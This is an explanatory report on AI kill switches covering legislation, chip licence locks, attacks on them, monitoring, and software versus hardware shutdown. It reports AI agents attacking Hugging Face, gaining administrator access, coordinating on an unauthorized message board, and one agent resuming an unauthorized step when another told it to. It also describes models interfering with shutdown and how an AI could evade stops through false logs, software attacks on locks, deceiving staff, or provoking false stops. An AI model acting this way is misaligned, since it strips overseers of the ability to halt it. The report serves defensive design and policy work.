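*f* × *P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the sudden surplus of power, *S* is the capacity of the running generators, and *H* is the number of seconds they could supply that capacity using only the energy stored in their spinning parts. If *H* is 4 seconds, losing 1.5 gigawatts of load on a grid with 300 gigawatts of running generators raises the frequency by about 0.04 hertz in the first second. On an isolated grid with 10 gigawatts, the same loss raises it by about 1.1 hertz, which could trip protective equipment and cause a blackout.

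One data centre is unlikely to cause that on a large grid. The 403 sites in the Harvard study used 82 terawatt-hours in a year, or an average of about 23 megawatts each, so about 65 average sites would match the 2024 event. But a single large AI site may be enough. Jacobs quotes Musk's claim that the second Colossus data centre was the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April 2026. If it drew all of that from the grid, disconnecting it would remove about as much load as the 2024 event. Grid operators could prepare with a few minutes' warning, and they would also need to coordinate the restart. Disconnecting dozens of large sites at once, to stop an agent that had spread between them, would be much riskier.

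### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would give the government an explicit power to order a stop but would not require anyone to install a physical switch.

According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover only companies that operate an AI system that passes the $100 million computing threshold, offer it to outside users over the internet and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* adds that the Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

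Each company would have to be able to throttle, restrict and shut down its model, stop it from processing new requests, and block suspicious accounts. It might also have to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which would reduce the disruption from a stop. The bill leaves the method open. According to DW, the company would disable or throttle technical processes rather than throw a physical switch. A software command could therefore meet the requirement, as could a chip licence or a breaker.

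According to Anadolu, the events that would justify an order include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its weights. Unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. Software is least trustworthy in some of these events. A company with only a software stop might comply with the law until its model disabled the stop.

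The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives directs the government to publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days of the bill becoming law. These standards could recommend hardware that works independently of the model.

#### Who would give the order

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue an emergency order through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials might first require the company to slow the system down or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order as soon as practicable and confirm that it had done so. Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers.

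If the government can order a shutdown but has no direct control over the servers, an intruder in a government network couldn't shut down every major model at once. But the government then depends on the company to carry out the order. If the model has already compromised the company's systems or misled its staff, the order may achieve nothing.

A company that violated the law could face fines of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). If a company earned $500 million a year from its model, 25 days of the higher fine would equal that year's revenue. A company that earned $50 billion would take in about $137 million a day, nearly seven times the higher fine. The fine alone might not persuade a company that size to stop, although the company would also risk lawsuits, lost customers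 and further government action.

The bill also fits the white paper's scenario poorly. The mid-sized firm running the agent might well earn less than $500 million from it, and the bill then wouldn't apply to the firm. It might apply to the original developer, but the developer couldn't stop a copy running on hardware it didn't control. The owner of the shared data centre could stop the copy, but isn't the kind of company the bill describes. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

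Adam Thierer, a critic of the bill at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason magazine that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law demands instead of competing on safety. His prediction about speed is consistent with the white paper's findings, but his prediction about companies is speculative, and it doesn't explain why they would build a reliable shutdown mechanism without a legal requirement.

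Deciding who may give the order involves the same trade-off as deciding how many people must approve a dormancy key. A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* warns that a concentrated shutdown power invites political or commercial abuse, while a widely shared one becomes useless when people need it. The Kill Switch Act leans towards concentration, since one cabinet secretary decides and the other two officials only advise. This should make an order faster, and the proportionality requirement is meant to limit abuse. But officials would still have to agree on what had happened, and false logs could delay them as easily as they delayed the company.

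Congressman Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year because AI models were already breaking into other companies' systems (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill was still in a U.S. House committee late that month. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

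## How these components can be attacked or misused

Any mechanism that can stop a dangerous model also adds to the system's attack surface, the set of points where someone could interfere with it. A chip licence adds the circuit that checks it, the servers and keys used to issue it, the connection between the chip and those servers, and the people who approve each renewal. Tamper sensors and remotely controlled breakers add further points.

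Possible attackers have different kinds of access. An outsider can usually reach the system only over the network, while the operator has physical access to the chips. A supplier can change a chip before anyone installs it, and a state may have all three kinds of access. An AI system can't touch the hardware, so it would have to work through software, networks or people.

### Causing a false stop

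The easiest way to stop licensed chips is probably to block the delivery of their licences. An outsider could flood the issuer's servers with traffic, and a state could cut cables or jam a satellite link, without breaking any cryptography. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends long-lasting licences and backup delivery routes, which would make this harder because the attacker would have to block every route until the licences ran out.

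An attack on the issuer would do far more damage than an attack on one data centre's connection, because every chip that depends on the issuer would eventually stop. The worst attack would destroy every copy of the keys that sign the licences, which would disable all the chips for good. A state or a malicious employee of the issuer would be best placed to do this. An AI system with stolen administrator credentials could delete any copy it could reach over a network, but not one in a safe.

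Petrie recommends encrypted backups, hardware security modules, and strict control over who can enter the rooms that hold the keys. More backups protect against deletion but give thieves more targets. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of destroying any one copy and a 5% chance of stealing it. With three independent copies instead of one, the chance of losing them all falls from 5% to about 0.01%, but the chance that the attacker steals at least one rises from 5% to about 14%. Encrypting the backups helps only if the thief can't also get the decryption key.

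People inside the building could set off tamper sensors on purpose, for example by sabotaging the cooling. If the sensors only halt the accelerators, the operator loses some time, but if they trigger permanent disablement, the operator loses the accelerators.

An AI system might also benefit from false stops. After several costly ones, operators could demand longer licences or disconnect the mechanism, which would make a later, genuine stop slower or impossible.

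### Preventing a wanted stop

The most obvious attacker of a chip's lock is the chip's operator, who has the chip and loses money when it stops. Petrie lists seven kinds of attack on the chip itself. The last column shows which of them someone could attempt through software, without handling the chip.

| Attack | What the attacker tries to do | Main defences | Software alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence reuse | Make one licence work repeatedly | A fresh nonce each time, or a counter that can't go back | Yes |
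| Execution bypass | Rewrite a program to use only the parts of the chip that no security block controls | An audit showing that several blocks control every path | Yes |
| Glitching | Disturb the licence check with a voltage change or a laser | Thousands of separate blocks, random timing, and detectors that reset the usage allowance | Usually not |
| Circuit editing | Alter the chip with a focused beam of ions | Very small features, security transistors beside essential ones, duplicate counters, enclosures | No |
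| Secret extraction | Read a key directly, or infer it from power use or radio emissions | No secrets on the chip, or a different secret in every block | Usually not |
| Supply-chain compromise | Add a hidden bypass during design or manufacture | Audits of the design, and images of a sample of finished chips | No |
| Broken cryptography | Forge licences | Several block designs, including some that resist quantum computers | Yes |

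Software-only attacks deserve the most attention in an AI shutdown system, because a model that controlled the host could try them itself. The other attacks would require human help, which the model might buy or obtain by deception.

Petrie argues that spreading the lock across thousands of blocks reverses the usual imbalance in computer security, where a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of bypassing any one block without damaging the chip, and has to bypass 1,000 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The calculation doesn't apply to a design flaw that all the blocks share.

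Inspecting a sample of chips works well against a supplier who alters every chip, but poorly against one who alters only a few. If 1% of chips contain a hidden bypass, inspectors have to image 299 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the supplier altered only 500 chips in a million, perhaps those meant for one customer, a sample of 299 would have about a 14% chance of including one. The inspectors would also have to recognize the bypass in the images.

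#### The variant without cryptography

Petrie's estimate that the variant without cryptography would resist guessing for about a year assumes that an attacker who has learned half of a block's secret from old licences always has to guess exactly 25 of the 50 bits in a new one. But the number of unknown bits varies from one request to the next, and the easier requests raise the attacker's overall chance of success. For each bit, the attacker either knows it already (probability 0.5) or has to guess and is right half the time (probability 0.25). The chance of getting all 50 right is therefore:

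0.75⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

At one attempt per second, each on a new request, the attack would take about 20 days on average. It would take 388 days if every request left exactly 25 bits unknown.

A second simplification, that licences never reveal the same bits, makes the design look weaker than it is. Some licences would repeat bits already revealed, so 100 licences would expose about 39% of the secret on average, not half. The average attack would then take about 2.2 years.

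If the block allowed repeated guesses at the same request, an attacker could wait for an easy request and probably succeed within about a day, so the block should discard its request after every wrong answer. Doubling both the size of the secret and the number of bits in each licence would be an even better defence, raising the 20-day figure to about 99,000 years.

#### Leaving the lock alone

An attacker can ignore all these defences if the issuer keeps approving licences. Petrie treats how to make authorization decisions as out of scope, so his tables don't include deceiving the people who make those decisions. Such deception may be the easiest route for an AI system, since an issuer who believes false logs will keep sending genuine licences.

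#### The Triton malware

Attackers have already reached a safety system through a network. In 2017, malware called Triton infected Schneider Electric controllers in the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers could change the safety rules because they worked through a computer that engineers used to program the controllers.

Some controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the malware. No injuries were reported. The US Treasury later sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the attack. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the operation's cost, but it clearly required specialist knowledge of one manufacturer's equipment.

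The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed it. A hardware key on an AI system could fail in the same way if technicians found it inconvenient and left it in the permissive position. The plant was also lucky that the attackers' error caused a false stop. Without that error, the safety system might have looked normal until it was needed.

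### How capable the attackers are

A lock that stops a company from avoiding a fee may not stop a government laboratory. Ansari therefore divides attackers into three tiers:

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules. They would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, or disguise their work as something else. Signed firmware and secure boot can address much of this today.
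- **Well-resourced groups that are not states** could also attack selected chips physically. Commercially available equipment can measure a chip's power use or emissions, or disturb its voltage.
- **States** have laboratories that can edit circuits and take chips apart layer by layer. Doing this to thousands of chips would cost too much, so Ansari considers a hidden change at the design or manufacturing stage the more serious threat.

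An AI system doesn't fit neatly into any tier. It could immediately carry out the same software attacks as a commercial actor, but it would need to recruit people with the right equipment for the physical ones.

Petrie designed his blocks mainly against a secret, well-funded project, perhaps with $1 billion, aiming to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The 10,000-chip threshold is sensible for preventing the training of a powerful new model, but too high for preventing a stolen model from running, which takes far fewer chips.

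Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuits to detect glitches and to keep their timing and power use from revealing secrets, and he says the published design's transistor count leaves these out. The concern seems justified for glitch detection and for the variants that store secret keys. It is weaker for the main design, where the block checks signatures with a public key and holds no secret to reveal. The chip should also have room for the extra circuits. Even if every block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 1.5% of an H100's total.

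Ansari concludes that designers should aim for tamper evidence rather than perfect tamper-proofing. For companies and non-state groups, breaking the lock only has to cost more than complying. An attack by a state should leave traces that inspectors can find later, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections.

That suits a treaty, where the penalty for cheating comes after the inspection, better than a last-resort shutdown, which can't wait for an inspector.

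### Stealing the keys

Someone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences without attacking any chips. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to approve each use of the key, storing it in hardware security modules, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

In his main design, the factory builds the public key permanently into each block, so if somebody steals the matching private key, the issuer can't tell existing chips to stop trusting it. The thief could keep licensing those chips until their owners replaced them. The factory could build several public keys into each chip and require signatures matching more than one of them, but it would have to do so before the theft.

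Attackers can sometimes extract keys from a hardware security module without opening it. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted encryption keys from the IBM 4758, a secure coprocessor that banks used, whose hardware had the highest physical security rating. They exploited a flaw in the commands that the device accepted. Because nobody opened the case, the sensors never erased the keys. The attack required about 20 minutes of access by someone with certain permissions, a circuit board costing about $1,000, and roughly two days of computing. IBM later changed the software.

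The break shows that a corrupt or deceived employee may be able to extract a key using a module's normal commands, but it doesn't show that the enclosure was weak. This matters if an AI system can influence the staff who operate the module.

#### Attacks on confidential computing

In 2025, several groups of academic researchers defeated the protections around enclaves by placing cheap equipment between a server's processor and its memory:

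| Attack | Approximate equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | $50 | Broke protections in Intel and AMD server processors that use older memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from an Intel processor |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems with newer memory, and undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs |

The most serious threat to a dormancy key that protects encrypted weights is an attacker obtaining an attestation key. The attacker could use it to make an unprotected machine look like an approved enclave. The key-management system might then send that machine the key to the model's weights, and nothing would alert the key holder.

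Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks, and NVIDIA's threat model also excludes such attacks. That is reasonable when the customer trusts the data centre and fears other customers, but it does not help when the operator is the one trying to keep a model running. The best available defences are guards, cameras and a rule that only listed machines in inspected buildings can receive the key.

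These attacks required somebody to handle the server, so a model could not have carried them out alone. But older enclaves had flaws that software could exploit. Ansari lists repeated failures in Intel's SGX enclaves, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, and calls their history cautionary. A model with administrator rights could look for similar flaws in newer products.

### Leaking data through the licence channel

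An attacker could hide stolen data among the nonces that chips send to the issuer, but this channel is too slow to steal a large model quickly. Petrie estimates that a chip could send 10 kilobytes per request. If 10,000 chips each did this twice a day, they would send 200 megabytes a day, and sending the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3 model would take about 11 years. If each chip had 10,000 blocks and sent 160 kilobytes per request, the time would fall to about eight months. But a 256-bit encryption key fits into two nonces, so an attacker who already had a model's encrypted weights could steal the key with a single request.

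The supplier is the most dangerous attacker in this case, because it could build a block that secretly produces chosen numbers instead of random ones. Such a block could send data in every request and still receive valid licences. A model that controlled the host would have more trouble, because if it replaced a block's nonce with its own data, the licence that came back wouldn't match the real nonce and the block would eventually stop. The model could instead send extra requests and ignore the replies, but the issuer could detect this by limiting how many requests each chip may make.

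Petrie's variant without random numbers would close most of this channel, because a guard can predict every bit of its requests and reject anything unexpected.

Location tracking creates a different privacy problem. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that "call home" features could expose the locations of sensitive sites. An attacker who broke into the tracking service could learn where a country keeps its most valuable AI hardware.

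### Misuse by the lawful key holder

A government or company that lawfully holds a dormancy key can misuse it by withholding licences from a foreign rival during a trade dispute, or from a customer who refuses to pay more. Because a refusal has the same effect on the chip as a broken connection, the holder could blame a technical fault.

Ansari warns that large AI companies might influence the rules to exclude competitors, and that authoritarian governments could suppress research they dislike. These fears are mostly hypothetical. Sharma knows of no widely documented case in which NVIDIA, AMD or Intel acknowledged remotely disabling chips already in use because of an export violation. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because manufacturers disclose little about such features and few such switches have existed.

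Clear rules would limit the danger, but they do not yet exist. Frazier (2026) says in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who may trigger an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act would settle some of these questions for AI systems, though not for chips, and was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

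Requiring every refusal to have a published reason and an expiry date would make secret abuse harder. Splitting the key among several holders would also help, provided they don't all answer to the same government.

### NVIDIA's case against built-in switches

The best-known objection to these mechanisms comes from the company that makes most of the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued roughly as follows:

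1. A built-in switch is a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers.
2. A secret way into a chip is a vulnerability, and hostile people will exploit it.
3. The Clipper chip of the 1990s shows what happens when a government builds in its own access.
4. A hardwired switch is a permanent flaw outside the user's control, unlike an optional feature such as remotely wiping a phone.
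5. Switches would damage trust in American technology and endanger the medical scanners, radar systems and cars that use NVIDIA's GPUs.

The company concludes that its GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them.

A scheme that uses the same signing key for every chip has a single point of failure. Splitting the key means a thief has to compromise several holders, and giving each batch of chips its own key limits how many a thief can unlock. Suppose a million chips share one key, which has a 1% chance of being stolen each year. With 100 batches and equally well-protected keys, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 63% a year, but each theft exposes only 10,000 chips. Losing control of all million at once becomes extremely unlikely, as long as the keys are really kept apart. Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so his batches would have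 to be smaller.

The objection is harder to answer for false stops, because thousands of blocks on a chip don't help if the only licence issuer is offline. Several independent issuers would reduce this risk but would give an attacker more places to obtain a licence.

NVIDIA is right that any switch enlarges the attack surface, because an additional lock adds more places for errors. But the company already guards keys that could change its chips' behaviour through a signed firmware update, and a documented lock would not be a secret backdoor. Its designers could publish the circuits and let outside experts look for flaws, although publication alone wouldn't remove them. Ansari notes that supporters of one such scheme recommend building on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source security designs.

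**The Clipper chip.** The US government introduced Clipper in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while still letting investigators listen. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, and the encryption method was secret. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found that a 16-bit check value was too short. It had only 65,536 possibilities, so a user could find a false value that the system accepted and keep the encryption while shutting investigators out. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

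NVIDIA cites the Clipper chip as evidence that built-in access creates weaknesses for hostile actors to exploit. Blaze's attack is better evidence that users can evade a control they don't want. With an AI off-switch, such evasion would mean that the system keeps running when it should stop. A 128-bit nonce avoids the particular flaw Blaze exploited, and a public design would have given experts a chance to find it before the chips were made. Clipper's commercial failure is harder to dismiss, because customers did not trust the chip even though its keys were divided between two agencies of the same government.

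NVIDIA's strongest point is probably about permanence. Manufacturers can repair firmware with an update, but they can't change a circuit or a built-in public key after the chip is sold. Using several different block designs makes a single flaw less likely to unlock the chip, but a flaw that causes false stops could still make the chip useless.

Whether a shutdown switch gives outsiders control over an AI company's hardware depends on who holds the key. The company could keep the keys to its own accelerators in a separate building, controlled by staff who don't run the model. It would then have a last-resort shutdown without giving anyone else power over its hardware. NVIDIA accepts software that users control, so it might have less reason to object to this arrangement. However, the switch would not help if the company refused to use it.

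Foreign buyers have good reason to avoid chips that another government can turn off, and giving their country some shares of a split key wouldn't settle the dispute. The warning about scanners and radar is weaker, because a rule could cover only large data-centre accelerators. But some hospitals and public services rely on those accelerators, so an unwarranted shutdown could still be dangerous.

Together, these arguments make a good case against a hidden switch that one government or manufacturer controls, but they don't justify rejecting a documented switch that belongs to the owner.

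### The chip-control dispute in late 2026

The US bill closest to passing would provide for locating chips but not for turning them off. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Congressman Bill Foster originally planned both to require tracking and to prevent chips from starting without a valid export licence.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as a co-sponsor, focused on tracking chips. An early version also required officials to assess whether chips needed a kill switch or a way to reduce their performance, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. By March 2026, the House version barred the required mechanisms from affecting how chips function, according to the advocacy group FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026). An amendment submitted to the House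 Rules Committee (2026) in June would have let officials require reports of suspected tampering.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called even the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could implement tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already exist on H100s.

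One proposed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Tech Policy Press objects that people could route such signals through other networks. Rerouting would normally add delay, so it could hide a chip's position but not easily make a distant chip seem close. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

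On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement weakens the company's argument that such features should be optional, although reporting a chip's location is much less intrusive than disabling it.

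Congressional leaders then agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last necessary approval came on 3 December. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it had passed one every year for half a century.

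If the act becomes law, officials could detect a smuggled chip and still have no way to stop it. To fill this gap, Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced processors, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

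## Hardware and software shutdown compared

Operating licences would add cost and new weaknesses to every chip that needed one, and AI companies can already stop their models with software. The extra hardware is worth having only if it would still work in an emergency in which the software had failed. Two large shutdowns in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI, provide some evidence on this, because both companies relied on software and published accounts of what they did.

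### How software stops a model

The simplest method is to end the program that runs the model. This takes moments if the operator knows which program to end, but a large company runs many jobs at once and may lose track of some. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room that keeps a record of its research jobs and can stop any of them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works:

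1. A researcher starts a job, such as a test of a model. The job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number.
2. The job sends requests to the inference engine, the program that runs the model on the accelerators, and attaches its number to each request.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring program has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and the engine produces no more output for it.

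OpenAI says a stop takes at most 35 seconds. The delay exists because the engine can reuse a recent permission for a short time, which reduces the number of checks. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output, so it works like a software dead-man's switch. An outage could therefore interrupt research across the company. After a stop, the job's own code keeps running but gets no further answers from the model.

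Operators can also revoke an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that it uses to reach other systems. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a product that can withdraw one agent's access, and later restore it, while other agents keep running. Axios describes a similar product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. The claims for both products come from their sellers.

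Revocation is more precise if each agent has its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular favours this approach in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. But operators can revoke only the credentials they know about, and revoking them doesn't stop the model from computing.

A developer can also withdraw a model from service by refusing every customer's requests for it, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

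Other software methods depend on the AI system's cooperation. Developers can train a model to accept being stopped or corrected, a disposition called corrigibility. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new training that rewards models for recognizing a broken or impossible task and stopping safely. OpenAI introduced it because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July rarely gave up. The cybersecurity test they were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorized message board, 93% came from those 198.

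Such training could make emergencies rarer, but it's a weak last resort. A model that gives up on an impossible task might still resist when someone interrupts a task it could finish. A voluntary stop is also easy to undo. In July, one agent paused because it recognized its next step was unauthorized, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to.

### Stop messages and KillBench

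A website's owner can't end an agent's program, but controls what the agent reads on the site and could put a message there telling it to stop. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, introduced a benchmark called KillBench to measure how well this works. A revised version from 2026 tests several models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3, which their developers have since replaced with newer ones.

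The researchers gave web agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal information and spreading misinformation. They put a stop message in the second page of each run and counted how often the agent stopped as soon as it read the message. The main score excludes runs in which the agent refused the request before reaching that page. For example, if an agent refused 40 of 100 requests on its own and the message stopped 30 of the other 60, the score would be 30/60, or 50%.

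The researchers also gave 250 harmless tasks to an agent running on GPT-5.2, to find out whether the messages would disrupt legitimate work.

| Message | Average stop rate on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Text from an automated search, meant to convince the agent that its task is illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
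| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimized on another model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best single result was 98.1%, for the automatically generated text and an image-capable agent running on Grok-4.3. The averages are much lower because agents differed widely. Across the four messages, agents running on GPT-5.2 stopped 46.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% for those running on Google's Gemma4.

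The person running an agent can also prepare it to resist stop messages. When the researchers instructed a Grok-4.3 agent to ignore them, the automatically generated text stopped 31% of runs, down from 71%. With a model whose safety training had been removed, the same text still stopped 39% of runs, more than one might expect, but the legal warning stopped almost none.

None of the messages reliably separated harmful agents from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that website owners limit the disruption by putting messages only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or account settings.

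Stop messages would probably work less well on real websites, because KillBench ensures that the agent reads the message, while a real agent might never visit the page or might discard the text. KillBench also ran each combination only once, tested only web agents, and didn't measure how much harm the messages prevented. A stop message could help a website turn away some agents, but it works only if the agent obeys, and people can't assume that it will in the worst emergencies.

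### The argument for a physical stop

The case for hardware has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A software stop runs on machines that a capable AI system may be able to interfere with.
2. A physical stop works without those machines.
3. A physical stop can therefore still work when the software has failed.

Forzani bases his design for an on-chip switch on the argument that software safeguards operate in the same layer as the models they constrain. The 19 July incident gives this argument some support, because agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which in principle could let them restart jobs or alter the tools that staff use to end them. In tests, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

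Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for real-time kill switches in AI clusters, equipment to detect abnormal behaviour, and protected circuits in the chips at a conference in California in September 2025. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports his complaint that safety work in software "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". He wanted to make sure that this was true. His call carries some weight because it came from inside a leading AI company, but he was describing what he wanted engineers to build. Control Room, the shutdown system that OpenAI announced a year later, is software.

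Control Room also shows that a software shutdown doesn't have to be within easy reach of the model. An agent that took over its own job's code would still need permission to get any output. To keep running after a stop, it would have to take over the inference engine, Control Room or an account that controls one of them.

An AI system may also be able to reach physical switches, since some breakers and all management controllers accept commands over a network. The conclusion therefore holds best for a hand-operated breaker or a chip licence whose signing key stays offline.

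### What a physical stop still depends on

Someone has to notice the danger before using a switch, and that usually requires monitoring software. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. There were 20 attacks that it never caught, and only eight that it caught every time. METR, a non-profit that studies AI risks, then spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

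If monitoring catches half of all dangerous incidents, a shutdown mechanism that works 99% of the time after an alarm stops 49.5% of them. Raising its reliability to 99.99% increases that share to just under 50%. The gain is small because hardware improves only the last two of the four steps of a shutdown.

Supporters of hardware can reply that a software stop depends on the same monitoring, so poor monitoring is no reason to prefer software. Licences also let people act without proof, since an issuer who is merely uneasy can decline to renew one.

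An AI system could also deceive the people who decide whether to stop it. No switch can correct a bad decision, but a rule can determine what happens when people are unsure. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. Under such a rule, an AI system has to convince staff that nothing is wrong in order to keep running, because confusing or delaying them leads to a pause.

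Letting any one of several keyholders order a stop would help too, because the system would have to deceive all of them.

A switch in one building can't stop a copy of the model in another. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that people would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

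The most capable models need many accelerators, which narrows the search for hidden copies. Licences could also stop hidden copies on locked chips, but not on older chips without locks. Software shutdown has a similar gap, because a company can end jobs only on machines it manages.

Even with a reliable alarm and a known location, the people in charge may be afraid to use the switch. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a switch could cause economic harm if people triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. This objection is stronger against hardware than software, because a physical stop usually interrupts more unrelated work.

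Designers can limit the disruption from a physical stop by dividing a data centre into small sections, and customers can limit it by arranging to fall back on another model. Contracts may also protect the AI company. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the customer's losses. The quoted clause doesn't clearly cover a voluntary stop based on a suspicion, so a company might still prefer to wait for a government order.

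### When both kinds of stop fail

Operators can use both kinds of stop, and the benefit depends on how often they fail together. Suppose a software stop and a hardware stop each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now suppose that a tenth of each stop's failures come from a cause that defeats both. That shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each stop also fails separately with a probability of 0.009. The chance that both fail becomes approximately:

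0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%

In 10,000 emergencies, both stops would fail together about 11 times instead of once. A single stop would fail 100 times, so the second is still well worth adding.

If the hardware stop's independent failures became ten times rarer, the chance of both stops failing would fall only from 0.11% to 0.10%. Reducing the share of failures with a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth would lower that chance to about 0.02%.

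The hardware and software stops could fail together if they rely on the same monitoring program, the same administrator's account or the same engineer's approval. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident recommends several independent controls for each of prevention, detection and mitigation, and warns that models may attack the controls. A breaker that depends on the same alarm and the same engineer as the software stop adds less protection than one would expect from its failure rate alone. Giving a second team its own source of information and the authority to open the breaker would probably help more than buying a better breaker.

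### Anthropic's suspension of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. The company doesn't say when the last customer lost access, so its account is stronger evidence that it decided quickly than that the shutdown itself was quick.

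Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

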